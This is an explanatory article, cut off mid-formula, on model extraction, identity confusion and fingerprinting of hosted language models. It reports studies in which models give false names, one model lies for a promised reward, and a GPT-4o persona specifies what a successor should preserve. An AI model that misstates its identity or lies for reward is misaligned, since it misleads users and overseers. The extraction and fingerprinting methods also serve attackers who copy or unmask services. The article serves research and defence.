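# Copying a hosted language model from what it says about itself

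## What does it mean to copy a language model through its API?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. Customers send text and get text back, but never receive the model. Model extraction means using a model's answers to build a local imitation of it or work out hidden facts about it. *Model Extraction*, a short explainer from the American research organisation RAND, describes the usual form, in which an attacker collects thousands of questions and answers from the hosted model and trains an imitation on them at a fraction of the original cost.

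Anyone can also ask a hosted model for its name, maker, size or habits. Whether the answers would help someone copy the model depends on how the model produces them and on what counts as a copy.

### How a hosted model produces an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list. These scores are the logits, and a formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

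$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in huge collections of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training then teaches it to behave like one, including what to say about itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models, run them and train them further. Models that share a developer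 and a line of descent form a model family, usually with several sizes and versions.

The operator of a service can also place instructions before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Without changing the model's weights, this system prompt can give the assistant a new name or forbid it to discuss its maker. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a paper on recognising the models behind online services, therefore treats what an outsider sees as the output of a model together with its configuration, meaning its system prompt, sampling settings and any other prompting techniques.

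Context can change how Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, identifies itself. In an example from *Many Are My Names* (2026), Gemma generates its name followed by "I'm a large language model created by the Gemma team at Google DeepMind." In a role-play test in the same paper, it generates an introduction as Lyra Silversong, an archivist.

Software sends prompts to a hosted model and receives results through an application programming interface (API). The contents of those results matter a great deal to an outsider trying to copy the model. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes access to text alone, access to text and intermediate information such as probabilities, and possession of the weights. Its table puts chat websites in the first category and APIs in the second, but this is too simple as a general rule, since much of the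 extraction literature assumes an API that returns only text.

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 as the next token after "The capital of Australia is". An API that returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities, reports about −0.105 in a single call. A customer with text-only access sees only the word "Canberra". To estimate the probability, she has to repeat the prompt and count how often "Canberra" comes back. After 100 repetitions, her estimate for this one token after this one prompt still has a standard error of about three percentage points.

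### Extraction as a training problem

Call the hosted model the target and write it as $M$. The outsider sends prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and collects the answers $y_i = M(x_i)$. She then picks, from the set $\mathcal{H}$ of models she is able to train, the one whose answers differ least from those she collected:

$$\hat{M} = \arg\min_{M' \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M'(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

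*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this definition for language models, but with a sum instead of an average, which selects the same model. The result $\hat{M}$ is the stand-in. The loss $L$ measures the mismatch, and for text it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the stand-in assigns to each token of the target's answer. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the stand-in gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Training adjusts the stand-in's weights to reduce the average loss.

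Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Extraction by training is distillation by an outsider, with the target as teacher and the stand-in as student. It differs from stealing the file that holds the weights. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists what the outsider needs: an endpoint that accepts queries, a way to write valid inputs, a large enough query budget, observable outputs, and her own computing power.

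*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which the target was Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 70 billion weights, and the stand-in started as the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main comparison allowed each of six extraction methods 1,000 queries, based on public collections of user requests, school mathematics, trivia and science questions.

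The loss in the formula counts only the prompts that the outsider sent, so a copy is likely to fail on other prompts. Any resemblance there has to come from generalisation or from what the stand-in learned before the copying began.

### Four goals that come apart

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several meanings of "copy". It first rules out the most obvious one, an identical set of weights. In many common networks, one can double the weights that feed into a neuron and halve those that lead out of it without changing any output. Both versions give the same answer to every query, so even a perfect observer could only identify the set of networks that behave alike, not which one is running.

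The strictest goal left is functional equivalence: $\hat{M}(x) = M(x)$ for every possible input $x$. For a model that samples its answers, this would mean that the copy gives every possible next token the same probability as the original does, after every prompt. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens, far too many to check one by one. Shortcuts exist for some small networks, but Jagielski and colleagues prove that certain networks require a number of queries that grows exponentially with their width, even when the outsider sees the logits. Even with the full weights of two networks, deciding whether they are equivalent is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

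Fidelity is a weaker demand. It is the probability that stand-in and target agree on an input from some chosen distribution $D$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat{M}(x) = M(x)\big]$$

Task accuracy, $\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}[\hat{M}(x) = y]$, compares the copy's answer with the correct answer rather than the target's, so it doesn't measure whether the copy reproduces the target's mistakes. An attacker can also recover internal facts about the target, such as the number of weights or the width of a layer, without producing a working copy.

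A quiz on ten capital cities can show how fidelity, accuracy, functional equivalence and the recovery of internal facts differ. Suppose the target gets eight right but answers Sydney for Australia and Istanbul for Turkey. One stand-in repeats all ten answers, including the errors, so its fidelity on the quiz is 100% and its accuracy is 80%. Another answers all ten correctly, so its accuracy is 100% and its fidelity is 80%. If an eleventh question asks for the capital of Brazil, and the target answers Brasília while the first stand-in answers Rio de Janeiro, then that stand-in was never functionally equivalent to the target, even though it matched on the first ten. Someone who learns that the target has 70 billion weights has recovered an internal fact, but that doesn't enable them to reproduce any of its answers.

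Experiments also show that a stand-in can do well on the target's tasks even when its free-form answers barely resemble the target's. Liu and colleagues scored their stand-ins on standard tests and, separately, on how similar their free-form answers were to the target's. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, because two long answers rarely match word for word. One method, Model Leeching, reached an average test accuracy of 61.05%, close to the best result of 61.12%, but had the lowest similarity score of the six methods, 0.073. Another, QEDKS, had the highest similarity score, 0.349, with an accuracy of 59.10%. This is probably because Model Leeching trains only on the answer parsed out of each response, while QEDKS keeps the complete response.

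The distinction matters more for a copy made from self-description, because a copy that gives the target's name and imitates its tone may look convincing in a short chat but fail to match the target in nearly everything else.

### From prediction services to language models

The first practical attacks came before chat models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked services that returned a category with a confidence value. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with $d$ input features, the confidence value is $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$. This rearranges to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$, a linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and $\beta$, so $d+1$ random queries usually give enough equations to solve for all of them. The researchers tested their attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts.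 On Amazon's service, they copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 650 queries, and the copy matched the original on every tested input. Without confidence values, their attacks on some kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Three years later, Jagielski and colleagues distinguished accuracy from fidelity and argued that a copy trained on answers would always struggle with fidelity. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, applied extraction to language models, though not yet to chat models. Their targets were versions of BERT, a Google model, trained to classify text or to find answers in a passage. The attacker had none of the original training data and sent scrambled questions or random words. The most expensive attack cost about $500. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the target scored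 85.8% and a copy trained on altered Wikipedia sentences scored 77.8%.

When Krishna and colleagues then withheld the probabilities and trained the copy only on the target's chosen labels, its score fell to 77.1%. This result is compatible with the hundredfold penalty that Tramèr and colleagues found, because the two attacks have different goals. Solving equations for exact weights depends on precise numbers, whereas an imitation can be trained on answers alone. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classifies the two separately, as equation-solving and substitute model training. By 2025 there were also surveys devoted to language models, and in one of them Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovering all the weights remains impractical for models with billions of them. An outsider with text-only access can still imitate the model and may be able to infer some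 facts about its internals.

### Two uses for a model's account of itself

Extraction normally uses prompts that set the model ordinary work, such as questions to answer, problems to solve or passages to summarise. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) observes that the known attacks differ but all have to send many queries that each look plausible. A self-description query asks the model about itself, and an identity query, the narrowest kind, asks only about its name, version or maker. None of the six methods that Liu and colleagues compared is built on such queries. If the answers help with copying, they could do so in two separate ways.

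A hosted model's answers about itself might identify it. If they point to a model family that includes open-weight models, an outsider could download a related model and start from there. Fingerprinting, which means identifying a model from a pattern in its answers, can work as well with a characteristic false answer as with a correct one.

Starting from a model related to the target may not make a copy more accurate. When Krishna and colleagues copied a BERT model on a question-answering test, a copy that started from XLNet, a stronger model, scored 89.2, while one that started from BERT itself scored 86.1. They called matching architectures "a secondary concern". Starting from a pretrained model mattered far more, since a small network trained from scratch on the same kind of queries reached only 58.9. These scores measure accuracy, but *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*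 (2024) cites earlier work in which knowledge of the target's architecture raised fidelity. So an outsider who wants a capable model should probably start from the strongest one she can train, whatever its family. Identifying the target is more likely to be useful if she wants to reproduce its particular behaviour, including its mistakes.

The other use is to teach the stand-in, either by using the questions and answers about the model as training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ or by putting the description in the stand-in's system prompt as instructions. Under the extraction formula, a stand-in could reach a very low loss on questions about its name and habits without gaining any ability in algebra or French. Descriptions of behaviour might teach it more if they were accurate, but *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' statements about what they would do predicted their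 own behaviour no better than statements about AI assistants in general.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have used an outsider's questions to a hosted model about itself to build and test a stand-in for that model. The closest work is an unreviewed forum post, *persona self replication experiment*, about a character that a system prompt had elicited from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experimenters first trained a copy of GPT-4o to favor this character, then asked it what a successor should preserve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, turned the reply into a specification and helped generate 50 conversations from it, and the experimenters trained a fresh GPT-4o on those conversations. With each identity rated from −2 to +2, the fresh GPT-4o's preference for the character over six alternatives rose from −1.08 to +1.38. The same conversations raised a Llama model's preference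 much less, from +0.25 to +0.42.

Unlike an outsider trying to extract a model, the experimenters had the character's full system prompt and could train the model it ran on. They copied a personality and did not test whether any skills were copied with it. A good deal of the likeness also comes from the prompt. When the original had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose the one from an untrained GPT-4o with the same system prompt in 39 cases out of 50.

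## Where do a model's statements about its identity come from, and are they true?

When someone asks a language model who it is, the model generates its answer just as it would for any other question. Nothing in this process checks which model is running. If the model gives the right name, it is usually because the developer trained it to do so or the operator put the name in the system prompt.

### Where the name comes from

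Pretraining text dates from before a model's release, so it contains plenty about earlier chatbots but almost nothing about the new one. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a forum post from early 2026, nearly all early assistants called themselves ChatGPT because their training data contained little other evidence of what an AI assistant was like. Similarly, a commenter on the post reports that some models trained only on text from before 2022, and not taught a name in post-training, claimed to be Siri or Alexa.

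Post-training can override the names that a model picked up earlier. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, compared base models with their post-trained versions, using prompts meant to make a model misidentify itself. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B claimed to be another known model in 21.1% of attempts, while the post-trained version did so in 0.0%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell from 28.8% to 8.2%.

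Nobody seems to have published how few training examples it takes to change the name a model gives. The persona experiment with GPT-4o comes closest, since 50 conversations were enough to change which identity the model preferred. However, the experiment measured that preference from the model's ratings of several identities, not from its answer to "Who are you?"

Developers can correct what a model says about its identity once users complain. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, at one point appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and gave a user a link to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek denied that Spark was a relabelled ChatGPT and blamed overlapping training data. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, later asked Spark a long list of identity questions, and it answered every one with the same introduction naming iFlytek.

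A small calculation shows why a wrong name may survive such training. Suppose a base model is nine times as likely to call itself ChatGPT as to give its own name, and post-training raises the logit of its own name by 7. The odds in favour of the right name are then

$$\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{ChatGPT}}} = e^{(7-\ln 9)/T}$$

which is about 122 to 1 at temperature $T = 1$ and about 950 to 1 at $T = 0.7$. Wrong answers have become rare, but they still occur. If most of the post-training examples were in English, the logit might rise by only 2 when the question is in Chinese. At temperature 1, this model would then still call itself ChatGPT more often than not.

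The operator's system prompt can replace the name a model would give from its weights alone. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of the programming tool Antigravity reported that Claude Opus 4.5 kept calling itself Claude Sonnet 4, which is the right developer but the wrong version. A reply explained that models often guess their version from training data unless the system prompt contains it. The person who replied had asked the same question in Antigravity and got the answer "I'm Antigravity."

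The remaining source of wrong names is other models' answers in the training data. If a developer distills ChatGPT by training a student model on its answers, and some of them contain "I am ChatGPT", the student learns to produce that sentence too. The same thing can happen by accident, because people post chatbot conversations on the web and pretraining data includes web pages.

A service can also pass the question to a different model. According to ПРАЙМ's *Anthropic уличила китайских конкурентов в скрытом использовании Claude* (2026), Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that DeepSeek and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had secretly sent customers' requests to Claude. If so, the answer "I am Claude" from those services could have been true.

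### How often the name is wrong

Li and colleagues tested 27 models with 77 questions taken from the internet and expanded with a language model's help. Another language model classified the answers. The researchers counted false names as identity confusion, along with wrong links, claims to abilities that a model lacks, and inaccurate descriptions of its purpose or version. They stopped questioning a model after its first confused answer, and seven of the 27 (25.93%) gave one. False statements about who created the model made up 63.13% of the cases, while almost none involved a model directly giving another model's name.

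*Just Ask* (2026) reports a similar rate, with 11 of 41 models (26.8%) naming the wrong developer. The similarity means little because *Just Ask* used prompts designed to extract hidden system prompts, whereas Li and colleagues mostly asked about identity directly, and a model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built a tool for recognising the model behind an application, and they also tried simply asking. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, list 14 models that gave a wrong name or maker:

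| Name or maker given | Models that gave it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-8x7B-DPO, openchat_3.5, openchat-3.6-8b |
| GPT-3 | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0, gemma-1.1-7b-it (also Jasper) |
| GPT-4 | Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct |
| OpenAI | falcon-40b-instruct |
| Codex, Google Assistant, Jasper | gemma-1.1-2b-it |
| Coral | aya-23-8B, aya-23-35B (also Sophia) |
| DeepMind | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
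| ChatBox, LaMBDA | gemma-7b-it |
| MOSS, FudanNLP Lab | DeciLM-7B-instruct |
| Open Assistant | Platypus2-70B-instruct |

Eight of the 14 models named OpenAI or one of its products. Pasquini and colleagues think false claims usually come from training on other models' outputs, mostly OpenAI's. That explanation fits openchat and SOLAR better than the smallest Gemma model, which named products from three companies. The two aya models gave the name Coral, which belongs to their own developer, Cohere.

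Even correct answers tend to be vague. Pasquini and colleagues found that only a small subset of models correctly gave their name or origin, and that these often gave just the family, such as Llama or Phi. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Answers may also differ within a family. Phi-3-mini answered GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly answered Phi.

These models are old, but newer ones still sometimes give wrong names. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a 2026 forum post, describes a survey that asked 190 models short, plain questions in eight languages with no system prompt. The survey excluded any provider that reported more than ten input tokens for the single word "hi", to avoid hidden instructions. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers contained one, and the median model gave a wrong name in less than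 1% of its answers.

The 60% figure depends heavily on the number of answers collected from each model. The survey used eight questions in eight languages and repeated each five times, which makes 320 answers per model. A model that gives a wrong name 1% of the time has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 320 answers, compared with 54% in 77 answers. The imaginary model above, with odds of 950 to 1 in favour of its own name at the survey's temperature of 0.7, would still have more than a one in four chance of giving at least one wrong name in 320 answers. Judging whether a model's answer is likely to be true requires its error rate per answer, which varies enormously between models.

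How often a model gives a wrong name also varies with language and provider. English questions produced the fewest wrong names and Japanese ones the most. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while the Qwen2.5 models often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.8 also gave significantly more wrong names through Google's Vertex service than through Anthropic's API. The post does not establish why.

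When some models get their own name wrong, they almost always give the same wrong name. Between 95% and 100% of the wrong names from Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 were Claude. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it gave more than a dozen different ones, and the most common made up less than half of the wrong answers. This suggests that the Kimi models learned a particular identity and Perceptron Mk1 did not.

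Models misstate their identity more often when pressed. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with indirect questions, adding up to three follow-ups when a model evaded them. Each model went through 90 or 120 conversations. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of them and Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, while GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B stayed near zero. Step-3.5-Flash's rate was 66%, compared with 27% in the early-2026 forum survey, which asked plain questions, even though the survey also counted names in the models' visible reasoning.

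A newer version of the same model may behave differently. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the newer versions had stronger identity training, but they did not test this. Their rates are approximate because a language model made every judgment. When they checked a sample by hand, they found that it had distinguished direct claims from hedged ones inconsistently.

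### Hallucination or distillation?

Li and colleagues blame hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements. They reasoned that if a model calling itself ChatGPT were really a copy of ChatGPT, the two would write alike. They gave both the same questions, counted how often nouns, verbs and other parts of speech appeared in the answers, and calculated the distance between the two sets of frequencies:

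$$d(p, q) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - q_i)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of part of speech $i$ in the two models' answers. If one model used 25% nouns and 15% verbs, the other used 28% and 11%, and all other frequencies matched, the distance would be 5 percentage points. Two sizes of OpenAI's old GPT-2 were close together on this measure. Models with identity confusion were far from the models they claimed to be, and Li and colleagues concluded that the confused models were distinct models whose false claims came from hallucination.

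This is reasonable evidence against a relabelled copy, but it doesn't rule out distillation. Training a model on a few thousand of ChatGPT's answers could teach it the name without giving it ChatGPT's proportions of nouns and verbs. The measure is also not very stable, since some models from different companies, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, looked alike on one set of questions and different on another. Li and colleagues also assumed that the developers were acting in good faith. Calling the claim a "hallucination" doesn't explain much, since the model must have learned the name somewhere.

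Lee and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They treat a slip under pressure as a sign that a model has learned from another model's outputs. Their measure, Identity Consistency Evaluation, starts from a set of true statements about each model, such as its name, developer and country, and 50 initial prompts. An automated tool rewrites the prompts over several rounds, keeping those that work, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether each answer contradicts the facts. The score is the share of attempts that succeed:

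$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |S_i|$$

where $S_i$ is the set of successful prompts in round $i$, $m$ is the number of rounds and $k$ is the total number of attempts. The loose score counts any contradiction, and the strict score counts only claims to be another known model or to come from its developer. The hard score adds a check for suggestion: the name has to appear in the answer without any identity-related keyword in the prompt.

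The check for suggestion makes a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 had a loose score of 0.34, a strict score of 0.25 and a hard score of only 0.07, so more than two thirds of its apparent slips disappear under the hardest criterion, perhaps because the prompts had introduced the other model's name. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their prompts contained role-play or strong hints. They also asked all the models who had developed "PersonGPT", a name that some models had made up during the tests. Llama, Gemini and GPT invented an answer, which shows how easily a model can name a developer for something that doesn't exist.

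Their most suggestive result concerns Qwen-Max-0919, a closed model from Alibaba with a strict score of 0.25. Of its strict cases, 32% involved Claude. It repeatedly refused to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude, in wording very similar to Claude's own. The open Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT instead. A matching refusal is more specific evidence than a matching name, because news articles about Claude include its name but rarely show how it declines a role-play. Lee and colleagues conclude that Qwen-Max had absorbed Claude's safety training. It was probably trained on many of Claude's answers, but this doesn't show whether Alibaba collected them deliberately.

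Microsoft's Phi-4 is a serious problem for using identity slips to measure distillation. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it did not get the highest score for identity slips. Most of its answers named Microsoft, or a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI, and the judge did not count these as false. The researchers infer that the developers curated the training data about identity. Phi-4's ordinary answers still resembled GPT's. In a separate comparison, they shared more two-word sequences with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o than even an earlier version of GPT-4o did (0.277 against 0.269).

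The comparison of base and post-trained models supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues interpret the higher scores of base models as a sign of more distillation. But Alibaba built the post-trained Qwen2.5-72B from the base version, so it inherited whatever that version had learned from GPT's text. Its score fell to zero because Alibaba had taught it to give a different name.

### What a false name proves about descent

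The clearest recent test case involves two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim, fellows of the research programme MATS, studied how both came to use Claude's name. GLM 5.2 called itself Claude unprompted in ten out of ten tests and Kimi K3 in four out of ten, according to ProKazan's *Китайские ИИ-модели начали выдавать себя за Claude*, a Russian regional news report. Kimi K3's unprompted claims stopped after 20 July 2026. A new system prompt or retrained weights could explain the sudden change.

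Berczi and Kim also looked at whether the name came with any of Claude's behaviour. As SoylentNews reported, GLM 5.2 normally gave uncensored answers to 17% of sensitive questions about China, but to 85% when the researchers told it that it was Claude. Its rate of lying for a promised reward fell to 22%, from between 63% and 69%. Kimi K3 could take the name with little change on either measure. The name is therefore connected to other behaviour in GLM, but seems closer to a label in Kimi K3. Part of the drop in GLM's lying may be unrelated to Claude, since giving it any persona, especially that of a helpful assistant, also made it lie less.

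Berczi and Kim say that their result is "not proof of a distillation", although they think it shows that Claude's self-concept is embedded in the weights. Their caution seems right, because using a false name as evidence of distillation requires comparing how often it appears in models trained on Claude's answers and in models that were not. If the rates were 60% and 20%, hearing the name would triple the odds of distillation. Nobody knows the real rates, because most developers don't disclose what they trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has also called itself both ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Chinese, and few people would conclude that Anthropic distilled it from both.

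A single false name therefore proves very little. The evidence is stronger when a model gives the same name consistently, in several languages, without a system prompt or a hint in the question, and in the other model's characteristic wording. Kimi K2.5's claims to be Claude and Qwen-Max's refusals meet some of these conditions. Even then, the evidence suggests that the model learned from the other's text, but doesn't show whether the developer collected that text through an API or scraped it from the web.

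A false name also doesn't show that two models share weights or an architecture. A model's files are better evidence of that. Li and colleagues mention that an outside developer looked at Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and noticed two renamed tensors (blocks of weights) from the architecture of Meta's LLaMA. Someone who can only send prompts can't see such files. A correct name doesn't prove that a model is independent either, as Phi-4 shows.

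A model's answer about its identity could lead someone who wants to copy it to look for the wrong starting point. Anyone can download GLM 5.2's weights, but a person who believed the model was Claude would conclude that they couldn't, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights.

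## Can those answers reveal which model is behind a service?

A model's answer about itself can be false or evasive and still help identify the model. When Pasquini and colleagues asked Google's Gemma models about their identity, the models replied that they were unable to provide information that might compromise their internal architecture. No other model in the study gave that reply, so anyone who has seen it before can recognise Gemma from it, even though it doesn't mention Google.

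To fingerprint the model behind a service, an outsider collects answers from known models and looks for the closest match to the service's answers. Even a false answer is useful if it differs from other models' answers and stays much the same whatever system prompt or temperature the operator chooses.

### What makes a question useful

Pasquini and colleagues wrote these two conditions as averages. Let $M_v(q)$ be the answer of model version $v$ to question $q$, and let $d$ measure how much two answers differ. The discrepancy between models is the average difference between the answers of two versions:

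$$B(q) = \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d\big(M_v(q),\, M_{v'}(q)\big)\big]$$

The inconsistency within one model is the average difference between its answers under two configurations $s$ and $s'$, which may have different system prompts or sampling settings:

$$W_v(q) = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d\big(s(M_v(q)),\, s'(M_v(q))\big)\big]$$

A good question has a high $B$ and a low $W_v$. *AdaptPrint* gives two examples of questions that fail. Nearly every model gives the same answer when asked who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, so $B$ is close to zero. When asked for a romantic poem, even a single model writes a different one each time, so $W_v$ is high.

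Questions about a model's own training often work well. Most models don't know the size of their training set and make up an answer, but Pasquini and colleagues found that the made-up answers tend to be distinctive for each version. Questions about names work less well because the system prompt often supplies a name. "Who created you?" was the most effective and consistent identity query, since system prompts changed the answer less than they changed the answer to "What's your name?" An operator who gives an assistant a new name, such as PetBot, may not think to change its stated maker too.

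Pasquini and colleagues nevertheless consider identity queries unreliable on their own, because many models give a wrong name or only a family name, and a system prompt can override even a correct answer. The answers are useful when a tool combines them with other clues.

### How LLMmap works

LLMmap, the tool that Pasquini and colleagues built, starts from a pool of about 50 questions. The researchers wrote some by hand and had ChatGPT generate the others. Testing every possible set of eight would have meant training about 537 million classifiers, so they used a greedy search. At each step, the search tries adding each remaining question to the set chosen so far, trains a classifier on the answers, and keeps the question that raises accuracy the most. Choosing eight questions this way means training only 372 classifiers.

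The search can select a question that is weak by itself. If the set already separates Llama from Claude, a question that only separates two versions of Phi adds more than another question that separates Llama from Claude.

Four of the eight selected questions ask the model to describe itself: who created it, exactly which model it is, how large its training dataset is and what its data cutoff date is. The others are a harmful request, a greeting that mixes French and Spanish, and two questions about climate change and the 9/11 attacks. Models refuse the harmful request in characteristic wording, and post-training gives them fairly settled answers on climate change and 9/11.

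To compare the answers, LLMmap first uses an embedding model to turn each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. It then joins each question's list with its answer's list and compresses the result to 384 numbers. A small neural network with about 8 million weights combines the eight compressed pairs and assigns them to one of the known model versions. The classifier takes up about 30 megabytes, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

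To train LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each of 42 model versions. They varied the system prompt and sampling settings, and in a fifth of the configurations they added retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. The test applications used system prompts and templates that had not appeared in training. LLMmap identified the right version 95.3% of the time, compared with about 2.4% for random guessing. Three questions were enough to reach 90%. Its worst result, about 85%, was for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with Smaug, another company's fine-tuned version of that model.

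Two further experiments show that asking a model about itself reduces the number of questions needed to identify it, but isn't necessary. In the first, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write questions for identifying a model and ran the same greedy search on them. Six of the eight questions the search selected were about the model itself, such as its number of parameters, token limit and training datasets. This set did better than one drawn from ordinary instructions, but worse than LLMmap's own mixture. In the second, the researchers used up to 30 random everyday tasks, such as recommending a film or checking some arithmetic, and still reached about 90% accuracy.

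### Combining two weak clues

LLMmap's classifier learns how to weigh the answers from examples. Bayes' rule does the same job explicitly when one knows how often each family gives each answer:

$$P(f \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid f)\,P(f)}{\sum_{g} P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability of family $f$ before hearing the answer $a$, and $P(a \mid f)$ is the likelihood, the probability that a model from that family would give this answer. Suppose that a service runs a model from one of three families, which seem equally probable at first. Asked who created it, the service answers "OpenAI". It then states a particular cutoff date. With invented likelihoods, the calculation looks like this:

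| Family | At first | Likelihood of "OpenAI" | After "OpenAI" | Likelihood of the date | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Family A could be OpenAI's own models, and B another developer's models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The answer "OpenAI" is about 3 times as likely from A as from B, but the date is 6 times as likely from B as from A, so B is ahead by almost 2 to 1. C is well behind despite its high likelihood for the date, because its models hardly ever name OpenAI. This comparison works even if the date isn't the true cutoff.

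The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent once the family is known. Repeating a question can violate this assumption. Suppose the service answers "OpenAI" ten times in a row. If every model in family B gives that answer 30% of the time, the ten answers favour A by about 100,000 to 1. But if 30% of B's models always give it and the rest never do, the ten answers favour A by only 3 to 1. A system prompt that names the wrong maker has a similar effect, since it can produce the same wrong answer every time. Answers to different questions usually provide more evidence than repeated answers to one question.

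### When the right model is not on the list

The three probabilities in the example always add up to one, even if the service runs a model from a fourth family. Suppose this fourth family answers "OpenAI" with probability 0.95 and gives the date with probability 0.60. If it had been on the list from the start, its final probability would have been two thirds. A classifier with a fixed list of 42 versions has the same weakness, because it must choose one of them.

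LLMmap's open-set version can accept new models without retraining. It reduces a set of answers to a signature, a list of 384 numbers. It is trained to give similar signatures to answers from the same model under different system prompts, and different signatures to answers from different models. To identify the model behind a service, it computes a signature from the service's answers and finds the nearest one in a database. Accuracy was 91% for models it was trained on and 81% for models left out of training, with only their signatures added to the database. The result was nearly the same for ten newer models, including IBM's Granite and the Falcon3 series.

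Recognizing a model that has no entry in the database is harder. Pasquini and colleagues found that a single cut-off for the distance to the nearest signature was unreliable, because typical distances varied between models. They therefore trained another classifier on the distances to all the entries, including their average and spread. On the ten newer models, it distinguished missing ones from those in the database with 82% accuracy.

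*AdaptPrint* uses a simpler rule and accepts its best match only if that match beats the runner-up by a minimum margin. A wider margin rejects more unknown models, meaning those missing from the reference collection, but also more correct matches. This tradeoff matters in practice for identifying recent hosted models, because the newest models are the least likely to be in the collection.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

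Customers often have a narrower question. They know which model a service claims to run and want to check the claim. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed, compares answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how far apart the two sets are with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

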